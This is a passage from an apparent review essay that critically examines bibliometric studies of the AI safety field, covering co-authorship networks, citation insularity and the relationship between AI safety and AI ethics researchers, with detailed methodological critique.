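A low rate of citation from NLP to alignment research is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLP papers cite other fields. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) measured this in *We are Who We Cite*, using 76,745 papers published up to 2022 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. Of their roughly 3.1 million citations, 81.8% went to computer science, which includes NLP, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics and 2.6% to psychology. The share going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

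Wahle and colleagues measure how widely citations are spread across fields by subtracting the sum of the fields' squared shares from 1. The resulting index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields, and it uses the same arithmetic as the formula for ties expected within groups. The index for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value, while most other fields did not become more insular. Even linguistics, the discipline closest to NLP in subject, receives a smaller share of NLP's citations than one might expect, so we shouldn't read a small share for alignment research as a sign of particular hostility or neglect.

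Their data end in the year of ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover the period in which NLP researchers took up RLHF in large numbers. *How Does Research Evolve?*, whose data run to 2024, likewise found NLP relatively isolated. Neither study measures the boundary between academic and alignment research, which lies mostly within computer science. When an NLP paper cites Christiano and colleagues, Wahle and colleagues' index would very likely count it as another citation to computer science. A large number of citations from NLP to the RLHF papers would therefore make NLP look more insular, even though many of them would cross from academic into alignment research.

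## Co-authorship among the authors of 200 AI safety papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Co-authorship shows whom researchers work with, which the reference lists of the RLHF papers do not. Anna Thieser and a colleague, both doctoral students in the social sciences at Columbia University, selected the papers and asked LessWrong readers to check whether they had chosen the right ones.

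The co-authorship network groups authors by sector, such as universities and companies, not by research community. A professor who has worked on alignment for ten years counts as an academic, so the network is only indirect evidence of whether alignment researchers and academic machine learning researchers have merged.

### How they chose the papers

Thieser and her colleague picked the papers by hand because they wanted to include those that people in the field consider its canon. They began with landmark papers and added others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. Then they checked their selection against four reading lists: LessWrong's "Best Of" posts on AI safety, the materials recommended by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the syllabus of Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, and the references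 in Dan Hendrycks' textbook on AI safety. They had considered a numerical rule for including papers, but feared that keywords would misrepresent such a fragmented subject.

This corpus is small compared with the 2,328 safety papers that the AI Safety Research Tracker found at three conferences alone. Most of the recent ones had no detectable link to a safety organisation, and few of those are likely to be on a list of classics. The corpus therefore probably leaves out most of the academics who took up safety after 2022, whose arrival is the reason to ask about a merger.

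Searching for prominent researchers also tends to bring in several papers by the same person, and each repeated name links one team of authors to another in the network.

### How much a shared paper counts

Two people on a paper with many authors may barely know each other, so Thieser and her colleague gave each tie between co-authors a weight of 1/√(n−1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. Each tie has a weight of 0.5 on a five-author paper and 0.2 on a 26-author paper. Each author's total weight is still higher on the longer paper, at 5 compared with 2, because each author has 25 co-authors instead of four.

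They call this Newman's weighting, but Newman divided by n−1 without taking the square root. He imagined scientists splitting their time equally among their co-authors on a paper, so each author's ties from any one paper add up to 1. The sum of someone's ties is then the number of papers that person has written with others.

| Weight of each tie | Author's total, 5 authors | Author's total, 26 authors | Whole paper, 5 authors | Whole paper, 26 authors |
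|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 325 |
| 1/√(n−1) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| 1/(n−1) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 13 |

The 26-author paper has 13 times the weight of the five-author paper with the square root and 5.2 times with Newman's formula, which matches the ratio of their author counts.

The choice of weights can change the apparent structure of a collaboration network. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, mapped collaboration among 750 universities using 1.28 million papers from 2014. When every tie counted as 1, the 702 papers with more than 20 universities each (0.05% of the total) produced 62% of the ties, and almost all the universities seemed to form one big group. With Newman's weights, universities appeared to work mostly with others in their own country. The square-root weights fall between these two methods. Author lists in the safety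 corpus are long, averaging at least nine names, since its 200 papers have 1,815 different authors.

### One component and its best-connected members

Over 95% of the authors belong to one giant component, which Thieser and her colleague take as a sign of a densely connected community. Weighting the ties does not change this figure, because a tie of 0.2 connects two people just as a tie of 1 does.

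Long author lists make a large connected component easy to form. A paper's authors are all connected to each other, so 199 links between papers are enough to join 200 papers. If 199 people each wrote two of the papers, and each connected one more paper to the rest, all 1,815 authors would be in one component even though 89% of them had written only one paper. Pooling eleven years of papers makes this easier still, since one person can connect a team from 2016 to a team from 2025.

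Thieser and her colleague also looked for the people who connect different parts of the network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness did. Most authors with several affiliations had moved in mid-career, often between universities and companies, and were not mainly graduate students who left academia after a few papers. Academics were overrepresented among the authors with the highest betweenness.

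The two percentages can't both be right if the group above the 75th percentile is a quarter of all authors. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454 people, and 60% of them would be 272, but 10% of all authors is only 181. Both can be right only if the group has at most about 300 members, a sixth of the network. The most likely explanation is that more than three-quarters of the authors have a betweenness of 0. The 75th percentile is then also 0, and the group above it is everyone with a betweenness above 0.

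An author with only one paper in the corpus always has a betweenness of 0, because that person's co-authors already have direct ties to each other. Such an author also has little opportunity to list a second affiliation. High betweenness and multiple affiliations therefore both depend on having several papers, so some of the contrast between 10% and 60% would appear even if changing jobs did not affect a researcher's position in the network. A fairer test would take people with the same number of papers and compare those who had changed institutions with those who had not.

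### Universities and companies

In a second network, the nodes are the 363 institutions. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the tie between the two has a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). Thieser and her colleague wanted a collaboration to count for more if it involved several people on both sides. Five authors from each institution give a weight of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. But 40 authors from a company and one from a university give 3.7, a stronger tie than five from each.

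The giant component contains 95.6% of the institutions. Elite universities rank highest by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if its partners also have high scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have more papers in the corpus than any other institution but rank much lower. Thieser and her colleague infer that these companies are more insular than universities and nonprofits.

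That may be true, but the ranking doesn't measure it directly. A company could also rank low because it works with small nonprofits that have few other partners. The share of each company's papers with no outside author would be a better measure, but the post doesn't give it. Universities may also be central for reasons unrelated to safety. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that academics led most of the joint university-company papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023.

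Thieser and her colleague also report an assortativity coefficient of 0.087 for the institutions, apparently calculated by type of institution. A coefficient of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means that no tie crosses between types. If chance would put 40% of ties between institutions of the same type, 0.087 means a real share of about 45%. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* reports 0.621 for sexual partnerships by race in San Francisco and 0.586 for American college football games, which teams mostly play within their own regional conference. By comparison, ties in the safety network are only weakly concentrated between institutions of the same type.

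However, this network leaves out work done within a single institution. A paper written entirely at Anthropic makes Anthropic's node larger but adds no tie. If a company wrote 99 papers alone and one with a university, its only tie would be to the university, and it would look completely open. Also, a company's same-type ties can only be with other companies, which are often its competitors. A coefficient near 0 is therefore compatible with the insularity that Thieser and her colleague attribute to the companies.

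An average can also hide differences within the network. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five networks, each with 40 nodes and 160 ties, that all have a coefficient of 0, although the mixing around individual nodes differs greatly from one network to another. Thieser and her colleague describe dense clusters of institutions of the same type. With a coefficient of 0.087, such clusters would be surprising unless some parts of the network are far more segregated than others.

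The coefficient is also a single figure for all eleven years. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) gives separate coefficients for each year from 2001 to 2007. The same calculation for safety papers would at least show whether ties between sectors became more common after 2022.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that academics and company researchers write AI preprints together much less often than chance would predict, even after allowing for team size and the mix of authors. The 200 safety papers seem more mixed, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the preprint study includes papers written within one sector, while the institutional network ignores papers written at one institution.

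### Fellowships and the choice of papers

Several commenters on LessWrong criticised the corpus. One thought 200 papers was too few and asked whether it included the roughly 185 papers from MATS and the work of other fellowships. The commenter suspected that fellowships might explain why universities looked so central, because they borrow mentors from other institutions. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and produced more than 220 papers, more than the whole corpus.

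How fellows affect the network depends on which affiliation they list. If a doctoral student spends twelve weeks at MATS with a mentor from Anthropic and lists her university on the paper, the paper ties the university to Anthropic, although nobody else at the university took part. If she lists MATS, it ties a nonprofit to Anthropic instead. Thieser and her colleague agreed that listing universities could make them look more central than they are, and promised to check how often fellows did so.

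A tie between sectors may also stay within the alignment community. Johannes Treutlein was a MATS fellow in 2022, then began a doctorate at CHAI, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. In a network of sectors, a career like his connects a nonprofit, a university and a company, but people do alignment research at all three, so it is weak evidence of contact with the rest of academic machine learning.

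Another commenter suggested repeating the analysis on a much larger corpus with looser standards for what counts as safety. Thieser and her colleague agreed that this would be an important check and planned to do it eventually. The first commenter estimated that adding all the papers listed by the fellowships and similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. That would give a better picture of alignment research, but it would add few of the university groups with no link to safety organisations, and those groups matter most for judging whether the fields have merged.

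A user called josh l objected that the corpus reflected what LessWrong, CHAI, Hendrycks and Barak treat as canonical, and suggested analysing citations as well. The user noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, and that even a strict relevance filter would leave a far larger group than the canon. Thieser replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions and asked whom else they should include. They had considered citations but had not found a convincing way to adjust for papers' age in a field that moves so quickly through posts and preprints. She also thought co-authorship was easier to interpret, since a citation can be approving or critical.

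### Do papers funded by large companies cite their own kind?

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues used citations to study insularity. They sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences by the funders named in the acknowledgements. Companies had funded 4,801 of the papers, public bodies or nonprofits 25,190, and 19,820 had no identified funder.

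The researchers calculated the share of each group's citations that went to company-funded papers. For company-funded papers, this share was 2 percentage points higher than the average of the three groups. That average includes the company-funded papers themselves, so their share must be about 3 points above the average of the other two groups.

Despite the paper's title, company-funded papers favoured their own kind by fewer points than the other two groups did, and Gnewuch and Ruas call the insularity of company-funded research moderate. But their measure does not adjust for group size. Company-funded papers are only about a tenth of the total, so a 3-point gap could be large relative to the share they would normally receive.

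These results offer little support for the idea that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind isolate themselves from other researchers. The citation study counts a university group with a Google grant as company-funded, while the co-authorship network counts it as a university. The citation study may also have counted company researchers who thanked no outside funder as unfunded. Its data stop in 2022 and omit NeurIPS, and Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI mostly publishes its work outside conferences. A company could also cite university research heavily while rarely writing papers with university researchers.

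### A field or a trading zone

Thieser and her colleague conclude that AI safety is less a unified field than a "trading zone", where universities, companies and other institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy. If they are right, alignment researchers and academics could work together for many years without becoming one community.

In a March 2025 talk, Thieser and Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia, also based this interpretation on 168 job advertisements, in which employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with industry innovation (Stanford PACS, *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series*, 2025). *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper with nearly the same title as the talk, written for an August 2026 conference, adds collaboration networks and a study of safety experiments to the job advertisements.

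The network is consistent with a trading zone, but also with other explanations. Thieser and her colleague argue that dense clusters of the same type, bridged by ties between types, would be unexpected if AI safety were either a unified field or two separate but overlapping communities. But overlapping communities could easily produce this pattern if most people worked on their own side and a few worked on both. The network also can't show what the institutions exchanged. A tie between a company and a university looks the same whether the company provided computing power, the university provided a student, or a researcher changed jobs during the project.

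A comparison with another field would help show whether the pattern is specific to AI safety. Thieser and her colleague first considered another area of computer science, or a technology with close ties to industry, such as blockchain mechanism design. A commenter suggested AI capabilities research instead. Thieser thought this would make a richer story but a weaker outside check on whether AI safety is unusual.

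## AI safety and AI ethics researchers: co-authorship and cross-references

The two largest studies of how AI safety researchers relate to another community compare them with AI ethics researchers. AI ethics researchers study the harm that existing systems do to people, such as discrimination by hiring software, and who should be held responsible for it. They have their own two conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), both founded in 2018.

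The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics differs from the one between alignment research and academic machine learning. A professor who tests chatbots for racial bias and a professor who tricks them into ignoring their safeguards fall on opposite sides of the safety-ethics boundary, even if neither has ever worked with an alignment researcher. Safety and ethics researchers also have a dispute, which Roytburg and Miller divide into two arguments. Ethics researchers object that worry about human extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Their critics reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system. Alignment researchers have no comparable dispute with, for example, reinforcement learning researchers, so the gap between safety and ethics could well be wider.

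The comparison is still informative because many ethics researchers are academics who publish at the same machine learning and NLP conferences as safety researchers, so it can show whether sharing venues has led the two groups to work together. Nobody has measured co-authorship on this scale for alignment and academic machine learning, and anyone who tried would probably start from the same flawed methods.

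### Sorting papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller started with the 102,329 papers from twelve conferences described earlier. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

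The keywords were also used to score each paper. The score is the share of a paper's matched keywords that are safety keywords. A paper with a score of 1 is classed as purely about safety, 0 as purely about ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers combined.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
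| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The keywords alone were a poor filter. On 225 papers with known subjects, they caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but they also wrongly flagged 41% of papers as safety and 56% as ethics. The detection rates are also inflated, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The language model filtered out most of the false positives. Two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed almost perfectly with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.925) and nearly as well with the model.

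Those checks mainly cover whether a paper belongs in the collection, and its classification as safety or ethics is less certain. The safety list includes "explainability" and "interpretability", as well as the everyday research terms "testing" and "validation". A FAccT paper on explaining loan decisions would count as pure safety if its abstract contained no ethics keyword, and a fairness paper that mentions a validation experiment would count as mixed. "Hate speech" is an ethics keyword, so NLP researchers who build hate speech detectors land in the ethics group whether or not they see themselves as part of it. The language model had also sorted each paper into safety or ethics, and comparing its labels with the keyword labels would have been a good check.

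### What happened to the mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report 83.1% homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and of those that involve an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that over four in five collaborations were between authors who worked exclusively on one subject or the other.

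In Roytburg and Miller's network, 51% of authors (2,328 people) were mixed, but the paper does not explain how they enter the totals. The reported percentages imply that the totals cover only two groups. Suppose 100 ties cross between the safety and ethics groups. For 73.5% of the safety group's ties to be internal, it must have 277 internal ties, and the same calculation gives the ethics group 214. Internal ties are then 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the reported overall figure. This is higher than either group's percentage because a crossing tie counts against both groups but only once in the total.

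Roytburg and Miller report these three percentages for each of ten versions of their networks. In all ten, this formula reproduces the overall figure to within rounding, so the calculation almost certainly included no third group.

They could not have left out the mixed authors, either. Pure authors have written papers only on their own side, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, and a network of pure authors would have a homophily of 100%. Since about a sixth of the ties do cross, each mixed author must have been assigned to one side, probably the side their score was closer to. The version published in July 2026 links to the code, which should show the exact rule for assigning them.

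The 83.1% therefore includes many ties between people who had used the vocabulary of both fields. If authors picked the subject of each paper at random, in the collection's overall proportions, 59% of authors with two papers and 81% of authors with three would be mixed. The actual share among authors with two or more papers was 51%, so authors do specialise, but half of the people in the network had not kept to one subject.

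The 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors make up 55.1% and 44.9% of the pure authors. If ties were random, 50.5% would therefore be within one group, which is the chance rate for homophily. Including the mixed authors could have changed the balance, but the reported percentages imply that tie ends were split 55.3% to 44.7%, which gives nearly the same chance rate, 50.6%.

Under random mixing, about 49% of ties would cross between safety and ethics researchers. Only 16.9% did, for an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.34. Newman's assortativity coefficient is 0.66, slightly above the 0.62 he reported for sexual partnerships by race in San Francisco. The chance rates for the two separate group figures are lower than for the overall one. Under random mixing, only 38% of ties involving a safety researcher would be with another safety researcher, and 29% of ties involving an ethics researcher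 would be with another ethics researcher.

Ratios of this kind matter in comparisons with other fields. *Closing the Gap*, Leclerc's blog post about the funding of the two communities, compares the 83.1% for safety and ethics with a finding that 64.8% of collaborations in Brazilian science stayed within one discipline. Leclerc warns that the numbers aren't directly comparable, but takes them as a sign that safety and ethics are unusually far apart. With two groups, however, chance alone would keep half of all ties internal. If Brazilian science had ten disciplines of equal size, chance would keep only 10% internal, and the ratio for ties between disciplines would be 0.39, close to the 0.34 for safety and ethics.

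### Co-authors who share a label by construction

Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, which also create the co-authorship ties. When two people write a safety paper together, that paper pushes both towards the safety label, so co-authors tend to share a label even if nobody prefers to work within their own group. The ratio of 0.34 would be strong evidence of separation if the labels came from another source, but this overlap weakens it.

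A hypothetical field with no communities illustrates how large the effect can be. Researchers choose co-authors at random and toss a coin to decide whether each paper will be about safety or ethics. Everyone writes three papers and gets the label of the majority. Ana and Ben have one joint paper, which is about safety. Ana gets the safety label unless both of her other papers are about ethics, so her probability of getting it is 3/4, and so is Ben's. Both are labelled safety with probability 9/16 and both ethics with probability 1/16, so their labels match 62.5% of the time.

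| Papers per author | Papers the two wrote together | Ties that join the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 57.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 53.7% |

The correct answer in every row is that group membership made no difference to who worked with whom. The bias is worst for people who have few papers and for people who keep writing with the same colleagues, both of which are common in academic research. Doctoral students in the same lab, for example, may have written all their papers together. Roytburg and Miller avoided the most extreme case by dropping authors with a single paper, who were 78% of the total. Two people whose only paper is one they wrote together always match.

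Shuffling labels does not correct for this circularity, because it breaks the connection between the labels and the papers. In the coin-tossing field, the shuffled networks would have a homophily of about 50%. With thousands of ties, hardly any would come near 62.5%, so the test would show a highly significant separation that does not exist. Rewiring also fails, because it separates the ties from the papers that produced the labels. Roytburg and Miller found their homophily significant under both null models (p well below 0.01), but neither result shows how much of it comes from the circularity.

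A suitable null model would shuffle the subjects among the papers, keep the record of who wrote what, and then relabel every author. In the invented coin-tossing field this would give 62.5%, the same as the observed figure, so the apparent separation would disappear. This adapts Farine's advice to shuffle the raw observations before building the network. An analyst could also label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together, which would bring the figure for that field back to 50%.

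Authors' relationships affect keyword labels through their joint papers, even though labelling by keyword looks more objective than Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule for sorting interpretability researchers.

How much of the 83.1% comes from circularity is unknown, but it is probably not all of it, because Roytburg and Miller also built a second network that doesn't have the problem. It links papers that share an author, and each paper's label comes from its own text, so nothing forces linked papers to match. Homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. The cross-group ratio was 0.60, so links between safety papers and ethics papers were 40% rarer than chance, compared with 66% rarer in the author network.

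Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference between the networks to a few authors who work on both sides, making the literature look more integrated than its authors are. Circular labels would produce the same difference. We should probably trust the network of papers more, but it only measures whether people who write on one subject stick to it. Prolific authors also dominate it. Someone with twenty papers creates 190 ties between those papers, so a few specialised professors could account for much of the separation.

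Circularity might also explain why homophily rose when Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors, from 83.1% to 89.7% after 200 removals and to 90.7% after 400. They concluded that these authors had been linking the two communities. But the best-connected authors tend to have many papers, so their labels depend little on any one paper. Removing them leaves authors with few papers, whose labels depend heavily on their joint work, so homophily would rise even if the removed authors had played no special role.

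Some of the remaining separation may come from where people publish. Of the 6,442 papers, 1,349 appeared at FAccT or AIES, and 112 appeared at the one conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Another 2,156 came from NLP conferences, where bias and hate speech are long-standing subjects. If most ethics authors worked in NLP or on FAccT topics and most safety authors worked in machine learning, some of the separation between safety and ethics would be the ordinary separation between those fields. Neither null model holds the conference fixed, so neither rules this out.

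### Whether a few authors hold the two sides together

Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between safety and ethics as extremely fragile. To test this, they took the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the most connected people. The top 1% of authors by number of collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract credits the second result to 5% of papers, but the calculation is about authors.)

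When the labels were shuffled, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. These shares are 5.1 and 1.7 points lower than with the real labels, and the differences are statistically significant but small. Two groups picked at random from the same network would therefore depend on the same well-connected people almost as much as safety and ethics researchers do. Co-authorship networks generally have a few people who link many others, which explains most of the 58.0% found for the top 1% with the real labels.

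The claim of fragility rests on what happened to these shares when Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, real | Top 1%, shuffled labels | Top 1%, rewired | Top 5%, real | Top 5%, shuffled labels | Top 5%, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
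| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

They write that the drop "far outpaces the decay in our null models". The numbers don't support this. The share of the top 1% falls to zero at the same point in the null models too. Over 200 removals, the share of the top 5% falls less in the real network (37 points) than in the null models with shuffled labels (39) or rewired ties (59).

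The zeros probably result from the procedure. If the analyst redrew the list of the top 1% after each removal, the people on it would always be on some of the paths. A share of exactly zero makes sense only if the list was fixed at the start and everyone on it was among the first 100 authors removed, because removed authors can't be on any path.

Paths between safety and ethics researchers still existed after 100 removals, and the remaining members of the top 5% were on 81.8% of them. The 0.0% figure therefore does not mean that the two groups had lost contact, as Leclerc implies in reporting that connectivity between the communities "drops to zero" without the top 1%. A proper test of fragility would remove the same authors and count how many pairs of safety and ethics researchers could still reach each other, compared with pairs within the same group.

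### How far apart the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller measure how many pairs are connected in the complete network. The table gives the share connected by a chain of at most three, five or seven ties.

| Longest chain allowed | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ties | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 ties | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 ties | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

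With chains of five or seven ties, ethics researchers could reach safety researchers more often than they could reach each other. This would be surprising if the two groups were sharply divided. It suggests that safety researchers are more closely connected in general, and that ethics researchers benefit somewhat from those connections. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-group rate with the average of the two within-group rates. Cross-group pairs were 2.4 points behind that average at five ties (p < 0.01) and 1.0 point behind at seven, which was not significant.

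They also compare the 16.9% at five ties with 21.5%, the figure for randomly shuffled labels, which gives the ratio of 0.79 mentioned earlier. The 21.5% looks too high. Shuffling makes every pair of authors equally likely to become a safety–ethics pair, so the expected figure is the share of all pairs connected within five ties. That share is the average of 23.6% for safety pairs, 15.0% for ethics pairs and 16.9% for mixed pairs, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. With 1,233 safety and 1,003 ethics authors, it comes to 18.6%. To reach 21.5%, safety researchers would have to make up about 83% of the network.

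One explanation is that the shuffle reassigned the safety and ethics labels among all 4,564 authors, while the 16.9% covers only pairs of pure authors. Mixed authors probably have more papers and collaborators, since covering both subjects takes several papers, and including them would raise the average. If so, the comparison is between less connected people and the whole network. The ratio of 16.9% to 18.6% is 0.91, so safety and ethics researchers are only slightly harder to connect than chance would predict.

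All these results pool 2020 to 2025. The number of safety and ethics papers in the collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but Roytburg and Miller give a single homophily figure for the whole period. That figure can't show whether the two groups moved closer together after ChatGPT's release.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's fields. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. The safety papers, which run up to July 2025, come from an earlier literature review and from the websites of individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.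 The collection leaves out blog posts, but it represents alignment organisations better than conference proceedings do.

A language model read the papers and scored each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the two. Integration is how far it combines the concerns of both. High and low scores on the two scales give four types of paper, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call modes of engagement:

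| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical bridging | high | high | 38 | 21 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 48 | 24 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 6 | 26 |
| Disengagement | low | low | the rest | the rest |

The first three modes contain 163 papers, and the other 95.4% of the collection is disengaged. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are from the ethics side, which fits the complaint that safety research distracts from present harm. Safety researchers wrote more of the papers that try to bring the fields together than ethics researchers did. Some of these counts are calculated from reported percentages.

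Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recorded whether a paper refers to the other field or its literature at all. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers do. These shares are much higher than the 4.6% of papers outside the disengaged mode because a paper that cites a fairness study in its introduction without discussing it further still counts as disengaged.

The word "disengagement" is stronger than the scores support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but a low score only means that the model found no discussion of the other field. The model was instructed not to count using the other field's topics or methods as engagement in itself, so a FAccT paper that studies RLHF gets the lowest score unless it also addresses safety research as a field. Most technical papers don't discuss how their field relates to its neighbours.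 A machine translation paper, for example, would rarely discuss the priorities of computer vision. Without the same scores for another pair of neighbouring fields, we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

Some of the safety papers had little reason to mention ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not focus on safety, yet one of their examples of research on malicious deepfakes is *Consistency Models* (2023), an OpenAI paper about generating images in fewer steps. One of their examples of research on the reliability of benchmarks is a test of how well models handle very long documents. Including papers like these raises the share counted as disengaged.

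The scores are only moderately reliable. On 272 papers, human annotators and the model agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. After the annotators had seen the model's reasons, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, the figures that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present as final. Seeing the reasons may have helped annotators notice passages they had missed, but it may also have persuaded them to accept the model's answer. The lower figures better indicate what independent readers would conclude.

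This uncertainty matters much more for the small modes than for the large one. If the model wrongly put just 2% of the disengaged papers into the other modes, about 68 of the 163 papers there, or two-fifths, would be misclassified. The overall finding is safer because 86% of papers would still be disengaged even if three times as many engaged with the other field as the model found.

### Shared subjects and similar wording

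Disengaged papers often covered the other field's subjects. One of the two researchers separately assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies from a combined list for both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that 28% of the categories given to disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17% of those given to disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list. The overlap included explanations of how models work, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The percentages are approximate because nobody independently checked the assignments and the two lists contain similar entries (jailbreaking appears on both).

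Papers that engaged with the other field mostly dealt with values and governance, and seldom with technical work. Discrimination came up as a risk in 42% to 50% of the papers in the three engaged modes, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% of the engaged papers worked on methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of the disengaged ones, and only 3% to 10% worked on transparency and interpretability, compared with 19%. These differences are not significant after correction for the number of tests, though they point the same way in every mode. If the pattern is real, researchers in the two fields who study how models work internally rarely discuss each other's fields, even though interpretability is one of the subjects they most clearly share.

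Open disagreement was also uncommon. A language model recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the engaged papers. About 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified or conditional, and only 1.4% rejected the risk or remedy. Many of the objections between the fields concern priorities, so authors can accept that a risk is real and still think it gets too much attention. No person independently checked this coding either.

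The study's only evidence of change over time comes from the wording of titles and abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used SentenceBERT, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar each year's safety and ethics papers were. The similarity increased over time. They also compared each safety paper with the average ethics paper, and vice versa, and found that safety papers had moved towards ethics more than ethics papers had moved towards safety. They show this in a chart but give no figures in the text, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

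They suggest that the two fields may be converging in meaning, but add that AI writing tools could be making all papers sound alike. A simpler possibility is that abstracts became more similar because researchers in both fields began to write about chatbots, even if nobody in one field had read anything from the other. Like the map of forum posts and arXiv papers, the measure picks up shared subjects and style, and cannot separate them from shared knowledge.

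### Comparing the two studies

Both studies find that most researchers stay within their own field, and that the two fields share more subjects than they do researchers. This agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible because the studies have different weaknesses. Roytburg and Miller's circular labels inflate the homophily they report, but can't affect whether a paper mentions the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's demanding definition of engagement doesn't affect who wrote papers with whom.

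| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | Matched by keyword at twelve conferences | Collected from a review and from safety organisations and researchers |
| Ethics papers | Matched by keyword at the same conferences | All papers at AIES and FAccT |
| Kind of contact | Writing papers together | Discussing or mentioning the other field |
| Main result | 83.1% of ties internal, 51% by chance | 95.4% of papers disengaged, no chance rate |
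| Change over time | Not measured | Wording became more similar |

The two studies also cover different groups. Roytburg and Miller count an NLP researcher who works on hate speech as an ethics researcher even if that person has never published at AIES or FAccT, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection leaves that researcher out. Their collection includes Anthropic reports that never went to a conference, which are missing from Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network. The size of the gap in one study therefore can't be used to check the size of the gap in the other.

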